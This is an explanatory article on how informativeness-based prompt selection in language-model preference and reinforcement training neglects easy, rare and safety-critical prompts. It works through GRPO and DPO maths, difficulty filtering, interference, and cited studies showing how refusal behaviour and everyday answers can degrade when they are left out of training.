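# What selecting prompts by informativeness neglects: easy, rare and safety-critical requests in language-model preference training

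## What does it mean to select prompts by informativeness?

In preference training, developers adjust a language model to favour responses that people, or other models standing in for people, judge to be better. Preference training follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and it shapes the model's tone, its helpfulness and what it refuses to do.

A prompt pool is the full set of requests that developers could train a model on, such as questions about cooking or code, letters to draft, and requests the model should decline. Developers often use only part of the pool. One common way to choose that part is to give each prompt an informativeness score, a number meant to predict how much the model will learn from it, and to train on the prompts that score well. A prompt can score badly because the model already handles it reliably, or because the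 score can't measure what the prompt is useful for.

### How preference training works

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a pipeline of three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on example conversations, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing text. They then collect preference labels to train a reward model. The model samples two or more responses to a prompt $x$, and a person or a judging model marks one of them, $y_w$, as better than another, $y_l$. The reward model trained on these labels gives any response $y$ a numerical score $r(x,y)$. In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the language model, now called the policy and written $\pi$, to produce higher-scoring responses.

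The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean a coin flip, and a difference of 2 means that the judge picks the higher-scoring response about 88% of the time. The reinforcement learning step then maximises

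$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy moves away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a copy of the policy from before this stage. The penalty is included because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. It treats the policy's own probabilities as an implicit reward and trains directly on labelled pairs:

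$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The gradient of this loss weights each pair by $w = \sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$. The weight is about 0.02 for a pair the policy already ranks correctly by a margin of 4, and about 0.98 for one it ranks wrongly by the same margin. So DPO gives easy pairs less weight even without any data selection.

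Developers usually repeat the whole cycle. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) describe a typical version that includes selection. In each round, they draw a large random batch of prompts and have the current policy write two responses to each. They then score the results, send only the top-scoring pairs for labelling, and fine-tune with DPO. The rounds continue until the labelling budget runs out.

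### Why developers select at all

Labelling takes money and time. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of open reward models, fewer than 20 trained annotators together labelled some 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. At that pace, 100,000 pairs would take about 33 to 50 weeks. Lambert estimates that a human label costs from $1 to more than $10, and a label from an AI judge less than a cent. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly with the number of responses to a prompt, and eight responses make 28 pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, therefore treats the choice of which pairs to label, and by whom, as a problem in experimental design.

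Cheap AI labels and automatic checks remove much of this cost, but the responses still take computation to generate. The system in *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for reinforcement learning on mathematics, samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts at every step, for a total of 8,192 responses of up to about 20,000 tokens each. According to Lambert, single experiments on how such training scales can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. If a large share of those responses doesn't change the model, dropping their prompts seems to save computation without losing anything.

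### Four kinds of score

Reward spread measures how much the scores of several responses to one prompt differ. For $G$ responses with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$ and mean $\bar r$ it is usually the variance:

$$\text{spread}(x) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} (r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

A high value means that the policy sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, which leaves something to reinforce and something to discourage.

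The policy's entropy needs neither labels nor rewards. It measures how unpredictable the model's own output is, and developers estimate it from $N$ sampled responses:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi(y^n \mid x).$$

Uncertainty about wording is not uncertainty about quality, though. A request for a poem has high entropy even if every poem the model would write is a decent one. And because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, prompts that call for long answers tend to score higher. Muldrew and colleagues accept that entropy alone does not show how well the model reflects its judges' preferences, and they combine it with a measure of the predicted reward margin,

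$$m(x) = \big|\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big|,$$

which is the gap that the policy's implicit reward puts between two responses before anyone has labelled them.

Researchers disagree about whether pairs with large or small margins are more informative. Muldrew and colleagues choose large margins, reasoning that a confident ranking that turns out to be wrong produces the biggest correction. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) choose small margins, where the policy barely distinguishes between the responses. A pair with a small margin gets a DPO weight near one half whatever its label, while a pair with a large margin gets a weight close to 1 if the policy's ranking was wrong and close to 0 if it was right. Both groups report gains over random selection in their own experiments. *CoAct* (2026) credits its margin-score baseline to Muldrew and colleagues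 but selects the pairs with the lowest certainty, the reverse of their rule.

*ACTIVEDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a more complex score related to the margin. It compares the gradients of the two implicit rewards instead of the rewards themselves, and discounts directions that earlier selections have already covered. Unlike the plain margin, the score therefore favours pairs that differ from those already labelled.

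Judged difficulty, finally, is an estimate of how hard a prompt is. Where an automatic check exists, the natural version is the failure rate

$$d(x) = 1 - \hat p(x),$$

with $\hat p(x)$ the fraction of sampled answers that pass. Where there is no check, developers can ask a language model to tag each prompt as easy, medium or hard. The failure rate describes one particular policy at one moment. A tag is the judge's opinion, and nothing guarantees that what looks easy to the judge is easy for the policy.

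### Pass or fail: why solved prompts look useless

The case for dropping easy prompts is sharpest for verifiable rewards, where a check returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$. The reward $R$ then has mean $p$, and because $R^2 = R$ when $R$ is 0 or 1, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}[R^2] - \mathbb{E}[R]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p).$$

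The variance is zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ and peaks at 0.25 when $p = 0.5$. A prompt that the policy gets right 99% of the time has a variance of 0.0099, about 4% of the maximum.

The variance matters because of how group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works. This algorithm, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt and gives each an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than its siblings:

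$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training then raises the probability of responses with positive advantage and lowers that of responses with negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If six of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is set to zero and the reward contributes no gradient.

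Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, make the relation exact for pass/fail rewards. With a fraction $\hat p$ of the group correct, the update from one prompt is

$$g = \sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\;(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-),$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of log-probability over the correct and the incorrect responses. The square root softens the penalty on easy prompts: a group with seven of eight correct still has a multiplier of 0.33, against 0.5 for an even split. In Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, the multiplier is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ itself and falls off faster.

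A unanimous group is weaker evidence that the policy has solved a prompt than it may appear. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With groups of eight, a prompt that the policy fails one time in ten gives a unanimous group 43% of the time, and one that it fails one time in a hundred does so 92% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with solve rates measured over 64 attempts each by the model Llama-3.1-8B. At a group size of eight, 44% of prompts would give unanimous groups and therefore no gradient, but the model had solved only 7.2% of the problems on every attempt and failed only 4.0% on every attempt. Roughly three quarters of the unanimous groups would therefore come from prompts that the model solved on some attempts and failed on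 others.

A group of responses that all receive the same reward can still produce a gradient. In the original form of GRPO, the coefficient on each token is the advantage plus a KL term, $\beta(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi - 1)$. When the advantage is zero, the KL term remains and pulls the policy back towards the reference model on that prompt. Leaving an easy prompt in the batch can therefore limit how far the policy drifts from the reference model on it. *DAPO* removes the KL term, as do many recent recipes for reasoning models according to Lambert, and in those systems a group with identical rewards contributes no gradient.

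*DAPO* addresses this with dynamic sampling, which discards every prompt whose sampled responses are all correct or all wrong and draws new prompts until the batch is full. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that this tilts training towards prompts of medium difficulty. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) does so deliberately. Its balanced online difficulty filtering keeps a prompt only if its current pass rate falls between two thresholds equally far from one half, such as 0.3 and 0.7, and also refills the batch to a fixed size.

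They argue theoretically that the KL divergence between the starting policy and the best policy attainable under the KL penalty is at least $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, so the model can learn the most from prompts at $p = 0.5$. This bound does not hold as stated, because the exact divergence at $p = 0.5$ is $\log\cosh(1/(2\beta))$, which is below the bound for every $\beta$. The formula is a good approximation when $\beta$ is large, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the exact divergence peaks near $p = 0.1$, among the hard prompts. The exact divergence is still zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, and the argument from the GRPO gradient still holds because it does not depend on the bound.

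How much of this applies to preference labels is less clear. Bae and colleagues extend their analysis to reward-model scores that follow a normal distribution, where the divergence is exactly the variance over $2\beta^2$, but they ran experiments only on mathematics. A reward model rarely gives two different responses the same score. Suppose half the answers to an easy question score 0.91 and half 0.93. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −1 and +1, just as they would be for scores of 0 and 1, and the gradient does not vanish. The reason to drop such a prompt would have to be a judgement that the reward model's 0.02 difference is probably noise.

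### Selecting once or throughout training

Lambert distinguishes two kinds of difficulty filtering. In offline filtering, developers sample perhaps 16 answers to each prompt from the starting model before reinforcement learning begins, and keep the prompts that the model solves 20 to 80% of the time. In online filtering, they repeat the test on each batch during training, using the current policy.

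Offline selection leaves out prompts that the starting model already solves, and does not add them back if the model later gets worse at them. Online selection can in principle correct this if it keeps re-testing prompts, because a prompt that the policy begins to fail becomes informative again. Bae and colleagues ensure re-testing by taking the least-visited prompts first. They also found that the selected batches grew steadily harder for the starting model, while the policy in training kept failing about half the time.

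Choosing pairs before people label them reduces the amount of annotation. Online filtering on verifiable rewards mostly saves gradient updates, because it has to sample and check responses before it can discard them. It may also increase sampling. In a small simulation by Bay and Yearick, which used one adjustable number per prompt in place of a language model, dynamic sampling learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

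### Meta's Llama 4

*The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's April announcement of its Llama 4 models, describes a prominent example from practice. Meta trained the mid-sized model, Maverick, with light supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. For the supervised stage, it used Llama models to judge difficulty and removed more than 50% of the data, which had been tagged as easy. During reinforcement learning, it alternated between training the model and using it to filter the prompts, keeping only those of medium to hard difficulty.

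Meta trained lightly on harder examples to preserve exploration during reinforcement learning, as well as to save computation. It had found that supervised fine-tuning and DPO can constrain a model too tightly, which reduces this exploration and makes the model less accurate, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Meta credits the choice of harder prompts with a "step change in performance" and calls the continual filtering highly beneficial for the trade-off between computation and accuracy. Meta says the final DPO round, which dealt with corner cases in response quality, gave a good balance between intelligence and conversational ability.

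Meta pruned 95% of the supervised data for Behemoth, a much larger model that served as a teacher for the others. It did so for quality and efficiency, and does not say that all of the discarded data was easy, so this figure may not be directly comparable with the 50%. Meta then trained Behemoth with reinforcement learning on increasingly hard prompts, dropping those with zero advantage.

Meta makes these claims about its own models, without controlled comparisons that would separate the effect of filtering from the effects of its other changes. It also doesn't break down its results by difficulty, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the models got better or worse at the kind of request it removed. Besides filtering by difficulty, Meta mixed prompts for several capabilities in Behemoth's training batches, though it doesn't give the proportions. It also varied the system instructions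 so that the model would keep following instructions while it learned to reason and code.

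## Which prompts are left out, and why does that change behaviour on them?

A filter that keeps only prompts with mixed outcomes removes a much larger share of some parts of a pool than of others. These parts are called strata, and a stratum might be one language, one subject or one category of harmful request. *EP-GRPO* (2026) cites MT-GRPO, an earlier method for training on several tasks at once, for the observation that the share of prompts without a gradient varies drastically from task to task.

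### A pool of 100,000 prompts

Suppose the pool contains 60,000 everyday requests, which the policy answers acceptably 99% of the time, and 35,000 hard problems, which it solves half the time. Another 3,000 prompts are in a language in which only 2% of the policy's responses pass the check. The remaining 2,000 are harmful requests, which the policy correctly refuses 99.9% of the time. The developers sample eight responses to every prompt and keep the prompts with at least one success and at least one failure. They keep a prompt with success rate $p$ with probability

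$$U(p) = 1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

| Stratum | Prompts in pool | Success rate | $U(p)$ | Prompts kept | Expected in 5,000 drawn from survivors | Expected in 5,000 drawn from whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 60,000 | 0.99 | 0.077 | 4,635 | 582 | 3,000 |
| Hard problems | 35,000 | 0.5 | 0.992 | 34,727 | 4,360 | 1,750 |
| Low-success language | 3,000 | 0.02 | 0.149 | 448 | 56 | 150 |
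| Harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.999 | 0.008 | 16 | 2 | 100 |

Selection reduces harmful requests from 2% of the pool to 0.04% of the prompts it keeps. A training set of 5,000 selected prompts holds about two harmful requests, and roughly one such set in seven holds none. Selection also removes 85% of the prompts in the language where the policy most needs to improve. *ThinkPrior* (2026), a paper on choosing prompts for training on verifiable rewards, calls $U(p)$ the learnability of a prompt. $U(p)$ is symmetric around one half, so a prompt the policy gets right 95% of the time and one it gets wrong 95% of the time both score 0.337.

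The effect of leaving prompts out depends on whether training reuses the responses that the filter tested. *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling reuses them. The groups it discards had no reward gradient, and every failure that the policy produced on a harmful request is still in the data. Drawing 100 harmful prompts at random would yield only 0.8 mixed groups on average, fewer than the two in the filtered set. In this setting, training on harmful requests loses only what the discarded prompts would have contributed besides reward, such as the KL term.

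Offline selection is different because the policy writes new responses once training begins. It will almost always refuse correctly in all eight responses to each of the two selected harmful prompts, so these prompts yield about 0.016 mixed groups, a fiftieth of what the random set yields. In supervised fine-tuning, or in DPO with a refusal as the preferred response, even a correct refusal contributes some gradient, so cutting the harmful prompts from 100 to two removes nearly all of the direct training on refusals.

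Real success rates vary within a stratum, which makes some failures easier for the filter to find. If 20 of the 2,000 harmful prompts each made the policy fail half the time, the filter would keep nearly all 20. It is good at finding prompts on which the policy often fails, but poor at finding a low failure rate spread evenly over many prompts.

Selection also changes the weight an improvement gets in training. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) notes that GRPO in effect increases $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ on each prompt, where $p$ is the success rate, and argues that the way developers sample prompts reshapes this objective. The slope of $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is $1/(2\sqrt{p(1-p)})$, so under GRPO alone, one percentage point of improvement at $p = 0.99$, where few failures remain, counts about five times as much as one at $p = 0.5$. Sampling prompts in proportion to $p(1-p)$ multiplies the slope by that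 factor, so the point at 0.99 then counts only about a fifth as much as the one at 0.5.

The neglected part of the pool grows during training. Bay and Yearick find that dynamic sampling discards a growing share of prompts as more of them become all-correct, and that this share levels off below 100%. If the policy in the example learned to solve the hard problems 99% of the time, only about 2,700 of the 35,000 would still pass the filter. Skills that the policy learned early in the run would then be neglected, as the everyday requests are.

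### Rare failures need many samples

If a policy fails on a prompt with probability $f$, then $n$ independent responses include at least one failure with probability $1-(1-f)^n$. Setting this to one half gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{0.693}{f}.$$

If a model fails on 1% of responses, developers need to sample about 69 to have a 50% chance of seeing a failure. If it fails on 0.1%, they need about 693 for the same chance and almost 3,000 for a 95% chance.

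Such failures can still matter after release. A model that complies with one harmful request in a thousand will comply about a thousand times if people send it a million of them. Scoring each prompt separately hides this rate, but the developers in the example could estimate it by pooling the 16,000 responses to all the harmful prompts, which would include about 16 failures.

### Three causes of a low score

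Low reward spread on a prompt can mean that the policy is consistently right, that it is consistently wrong, or that the reward model scores good and bad responses nearly the same.

Where an automatic check exists, a selector has to record the average reward as well as the variance, because the average distinguishes a policy that is always right from one that is always wrong. In *Train at the Moving Edge*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in HIVE, a method for choosing prompts in reinforcement learning on mathematics and tool use. HIVE keeps separate statistics for prompts whose answers are all correct and prompts whose answers are all wrong, and adjusts separately how often it retries each kind.

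A selection rule can confuse prompts the model has mastered with prompts it always fails. *ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026), a method for training on mathematics, permanently removes a prompt as mastered when more than 80% of its eight responses are successes. The printed algorithm counts any response that ties for the highest reward in its group as a success. If implemented as printed, it would count eight equally wrong answers as eight successes and permanently remove the prompt. Zhang and Stratos write that prompts that are too difficult can return later, so their code may handle this case differently.

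A run of failures also doesn't establish that the policy can't solve a prompt. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier claim that some hard problems are unlearnable. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters five times on 1,023 mathematics problems. The earlier procedure set aside 218 hard problems because at least one training run had recorded no reward on them. When Chakma and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each, the model solved 116 of the 218 at least once. The model also improved during training on the prompts labelled unlearnable, at about a third of the rate for those labelled learnable.

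For a prompt with a true success rate of 2%, developers need about 35 responses for an even chance of at least one success. They may do better to supply a correct response from a person or a stronger model. They should also examine the check, because one written for English answers may reject correct answers in another language.

With a reward model, even the average score doesn't show whether the policy handles a prompt well. Suppose the policy writes four fluent and four garbled replies in a language with few preference labels, and the reward model scores all eight between 0.48 and 0.52. The variance is at most 0.0004, although any speaker of the language would see the difference. A selector that favours high spread will choose other prompts for labelling, and the reward model will stay poor in this language. Forcing the prompt into the training set wouldn't solve the problem either. Because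 GRPO rescales score differences, the policy would learn from the reward model's noise until somebody collected better labels.

There is little direct evidence on what happens to prompts the reward model scores unreliably. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) describes choosing a selection criterion for continuous process-based rewards as an open challenge. It adopts the hypothesis that prompts with higher variance are more informative. In its experiments, selecting prompts this way beat uniform sampling in overall performance, but that result doesn't show the effect on those the reward model scores unreliably.

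### The missed cluster problem

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples people should label. A long-standing problem is that it can keep passing over the same region of the data. *DEUCE* (2025) credits Schütze and colleagues with recognising this problem in text classification in 2006. They called it the missed cluster effect, in which the selection strategy neglects whole classes, or clusters within a class.

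Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give an example with points on a line. Two large groups at the ends each hold 45% of the points, and two small groups between them each hold 5%. The learner must choose a threshold and label everything to its right positive. It starts with a few random points, probably all from the large groups, and then repeatedly queries the label of the point nearest its current threshold. The first threshold falls within one of the small groups, and so does every later query. The learner keeps labelling the other small group negative, although it is positive, and converges on a threshold with 5% error, while the best threshold has 2.5%. Even infinitely many labels wouldn't correct this, because the learner never queries the group it has wrong.

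Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009), in *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, observed the effect in named entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, genes and so on in text. They built a corpus in which names of people were about nine times rarer than names of cancers, and the two never appeared in the same sentence. The learner started with 20 sentences containing neither. It then passed over people's names for almost 30,000 tokens when selecting whole sentences for labelling, and for more than 4,000 when selecting single tokens, all while confidently misclassifying them.

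The learner did recover, but by accident. It occasionally classified a person's name as a cancer with low confidence, and so selected it for labelling. The label lowered its confidence about similar names, so it selected more of them, and its accuracy on people's names rose steeply. In a biomedical corpus where 26% of the sentences with a common entity also contained a rare one, selecting whole sentences largely avoided the problem because it brought in rare entities along with common ones. Selecting whole prompts helps less, because a coding question, for example, rarely contains a harmful request.

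Active learning gave a similar result on news articles. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007), in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*, report that after 100 rounds of selection, about a third of the relevant documents in a Reuters collection lay in clusters that selection had missed. In one category, a classifier trained on every label found 77% of the relevant articles, while one trained by 200 rounds of active learning found 54%. About 83% of the articles the actively trained classifier picked out were still relevant, so checking only those would have revealed little of the problem. Searching among articles that contained terms typical of the labelled examples raised recall by an average of 5.1% in relative terms, but made no difference for the smallest categories.

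These experiments used small classifiers trained from scratch. A pretrained language model has already been trained on text from most regions of the pool, and an automatic check tests a response regardless of the model's confidence in it. The experiments therefore resemble language-model preference training most closely when developers choose response pairs before anyone labels them. A rule that picks small margins, such as Yang and colleagues' rule, skips every pair that the policy ranks confidently but wrongly. Muldrew and colleagues' large-margin rule would reach such pairs. Neither rule helps if both responses share the same fault, because no label can then favour the missing behaviour.

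### How training on other prompts changes a neglected one

All prompts share the policy's parameters, so a prompt outside the training set can still change. Let $L(x;\theta)$ be the loss on prompt $x$ with parameters $\theta$, and $\eta$ the learning rate. One step of gradient descent on $x$ gives

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(x;\theta).$$

A first-order Taylor expansion then gives the change in the loss on some other prompt $x'$, as *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives:

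$$L(x';\theta') - L(x';\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L(x';\theta)\cdot\nabla L(x;\theta).$$

In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) define transfer between two examples as a positive dot product of their gradients, and interference as a negative one. For example, if a model has two parameters, a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of $(2,1)$ on the training prompt, one gradient step lowers the loss on a neglected prompt with gradient $(1,1)$ by about 0.03, since the dot product is 3, but raises it by about 0.01 if the neglected prompt's gradient is $(-1,1)$, since the dot product is then −1.

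When $x'$ and $x$ are the same prompt, the dot product is the squared length of the gradient, which can't be negative. To first order, training on a prompt therefore never increases the loss on that prompt. If developers leave a prompt out, the change in its loss depends entirely on how its gradient lines up with those of the selected prompts. Training on hard algebra may well improve easy arithmetic, but whether it improves or harms refusals is an empirical question. The approximation assumes small steps of plain gradient descent, while the optimizers developers use rescale the gradient.

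The loss on $x'$ here has to measure behaviour, for instance the negative log-probability of a correct response. The reward part of the GRPO loss is unsuitable because its gradient is zero when all eight rewards are identical, so the formula would wrongly predict no change.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal (declining harmless requests), uses a more detailed version for the first token of a response. The change in that token's log-probability is the product of three factors: how strongly the training example drives the update, how much the gradients of the model's outputs on the training prompt and $x'$ overlap, and how sensitive the current prediction on $x'$ is. The sensitivity is close to zero for a token the model already predicts with near certainty, so well-learned behaviour is partly protected from change.

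The protection is weaker than it looks. The success rate on a prompt can be written as $p = \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. If training on other prompts lowers $z$ by 1, a success rate of 50% drops to 27%, while one of 99.9% drops only to 99.7%. But the failure rate on the second prompt has nearly tripled, and a test of eight responses would include a failure only about 2% of the time. If $z$ falls by 4 in total, the policy fails on that prompt about 5% of the time, and all eight responses would still be correct in about two tests out of three.

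*ReSI-Math* (2026) measured severe interference in a model that works with both images and text. Retraining the model on a single problem raised its success on that problem from 11 of 16 attempts to 16 of 16, but lowered its success on a related family of problems it had mastered from 64 of 64 to 23 of 64. That drop is too large to be sampling luck. Training on one problem at a time is an extreme case, though, because ordinary batches mix gradients from hundreds of prompts.

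*MCPO* (2026) reports drift in more ordinary training on verifiable rewards, with the online filter switched off, on prompts that the policy had mastered one step earlier. If that is right, leaving mastered prompts in the batch doesn't protect them, because their advantages are zero whether or not a filter removes them. They need another source of gradient, such as the KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained on 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved on either all or none of 512 attempts, and found that the KL penalty dominated the updates.

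### Does repeated scoring correct the problem?

A good reply to these worries is that an online selector can pick up a neglected prompt again once the policy gets worse at it. In the pool of 100,000, one pass of the filter keeps about 16 harmful prompts when the policy refuses correctly 99.9% of the time. If that rate falls to 99%, a pass keeps about 155, and at 90% about 1,140. Nobody has to list the strata or decide which of them matter.

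In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both the decline and the repair, mainly on image-and-text problems with verifiable rewards. They returned to prompts on which every response had once been correct, and in 269 of 1,275 such reviews (21%), some responses were now wrong. This figure alone is weak evidence of decline, because a prompt can get a perfect score by luck. A prompt with a constant success rate of 97% would still produce a mix of right and wrong answers in a group of eight 22% of the time. The same objection applies to *MCPO*'s comparison of neighbouring steps.

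Their controlled comparison is more convincing because luck in the original selection affected both arms equally. Starting from one checkpoint, they reviewed the same mastered prompts either immediately or after a delay. With a 20-step delay, the policy kept fewer of the prompts fully correct for most of the waiting period, then recovered once they returned to training. The gap grew with the delay, which was set to 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. Performance on prompts therefore does decline while they are left out, and returning them to training repairs it, but longer delays do more harm.

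Even with prompt re-testing, the repair may stop too early. As a rough model, suppose that other prompts lower $z$ at a steady rate $d$, and that the prompt's own gradient raises it in proportion to the reward variance, with strength $k$:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = k\,p(1-p) - d.$$

Damage and repair are in balance when $p(1-p) = d/k$. If $d$ is a hundredth of $k$, the policy settles at a failure rate of about 1%. That may be acceptable for recipes, but it is ten times the initial failure rate on harmful requests. If $d$ is more than a quarter of $k$, no balance is possible. The success rate falls below one half and the variance shrinks again, until every sampled answer is wrong and the filter discards the prompt again. Testing a prompt less often lowers $k$, which raises the failure rate at which the policy settles.

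Detection also takes time. At 512 prompts per step, the number *DAPO* uses, one pass through the pool takes about 195 steps. A prompt with a 1% failure rate needs 13 tests on average before it produces a mixed group, which takes about 2,500 steps. Failures across a whole stratum are detected sooner, because 155 of the 2,000 harmful prompts would produce a mixed group in the first pass. But Qin and colleagues point out that a run lasting a single pass never returns to a prompt, so any decline after its one appearance goes uncorrected.

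Because sampling responses uses the most compute, many selectors also avoid testing every prompt and rely on earlier scores, which go out of date. Wu and colleagues found that a large fraction of prompts moved between high, low and zero usefulness from step 500 to step 1,000 of a run, and that prompts chosen from past records gave smaller gradients than prompts chosen by fresh measurements. HIVE therefore keeps the part of the score based on past rewards at 0.01 or above, however many unanimous groups a prompt has produced. If that floor alone set the chance of a re-test, the selector would test about 20 of the 2,000 harmful prompts per pass and find one or two mixed groups at a 1% failure rate. HIVE then drops the half of its candidates whose wording is most predictable to the policy, so a routine request may be dropped even after the first stage picks it.

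Some designs rule out self-correction or make it less likely. Zhang and Stratos never re-test a prompt after removing it, and one lucky group of responses is enough for removal. A prompt that the policy fails 30% of the time gets seven or eight successes out of eight in about a quarter of tests. They found permanent removal sufficient in runs of 50 sampling rounds, which they evaluated on mathematics benchmarks. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) sets its thresholds on the assumption that prompts typically move from unsolved to solved. Its rule keeps prompts with rare successes more readily than prompts with rare failures, on the grounds that near-solved prompts have already passed through their useful phase. A prompt whose success rate has started to fall from 100% looks the same as one that is nearly solved, so the rule treats them the same way.

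Any re-testing is noisy when it uses few responses per prompt. Chakma and colleagues asked how well two independent measurements of the same model agree on which prompts have a success rate of 10% or less. They measured agreement as the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on either. They predict an agreement of 0.63 with eight responses per prompt and 0.73 with 16. Reaching 0.90 would take about 242. These numbers depend on how many prompts in their data lie near the threshold, but the difficulty is general. Pooling responses from successive passes reduces the noise but makes the scores less current. At eight responses per pass, collecting 242 takes about 30 passes, or nearly 6,000 steps in the example, and the oldest responses would then come from a very different policy.

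Noisy selection doesn't necessarily damage training overall. Chakma and colleagues compared two versions of a difficulty rule, one that removed 5% of the usable training signal and one that removed 28%. The models' accuracy on held-out problems differed by less than one percentage point, but the experiment was too small to detect a difference that small. An average over mathematics problems also can't show whether performance on a small category of prompts has got worse.

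With preference labels, self-correction also depends on the reward model. When a refusal has turned into partial compliance, re-scoring helps only if the reward model gives the new response a lower score. Otherwise the spread of scores stays low, and the selector keeps skipping the prompt while the policy gets worse on it.

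## Do models get worse at easy, everyday requests?

Suppose a model used to give a correct two-line answer when asked how long to boil an egg. After more training, it might get the time wrong, give the right time only after a page of reasoning, or answer correctly and briefly but in a colder tone. An accuracy test would detect only the wrong time.

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics with verifiable rewards, where an easy prompt is one that the model almost always solves. Such problems resemble everyday requests in that a selector scores both as uninformative, but they are a poor substitute in other ways, since tone hardly matters in a math solution.

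### Wrong answers to problems the model could solve

In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) tracked interference between mathematics problems during GRPO. They sampled four answers to each training problem from the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) and measured how probable the correct ones remained under the model being trained. That probability fell during training, though the model may still have reached the same results with different wording. Its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose steadily, but its Pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps.

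Pass@256 is a poor guide to everyday requests, though. For a prompt with success rate $p$,

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.6, a user who asks once is 40 times as likely to get a wrong answer, but Pass@256 stays at practically 1. Even at $p = 0.01$, it is 0.92. A falling Pass@256 therefore mostly reflects losses on hard problems that the model used to solve occasionally. This fits the breakdown by Nguyen and colleagues on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style problems of mixed difficulty. Accuracy tended to fall where correct solutions had been improbable under the base model and to rise where they had been likely.

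Their remedy drops easy problems by training only on those that the policy's most likely answer gets wrong, and adds a penalty for drifting from the base model's own responses. On MATH-500, three models trained this way were 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points less accurate per attempt than with ordinary GRPO, but still 12 to 26 points more accurate than their base models. The penalty may have protected performance on easy problems, so these results don't show that dropping those problems is harmless on its own.

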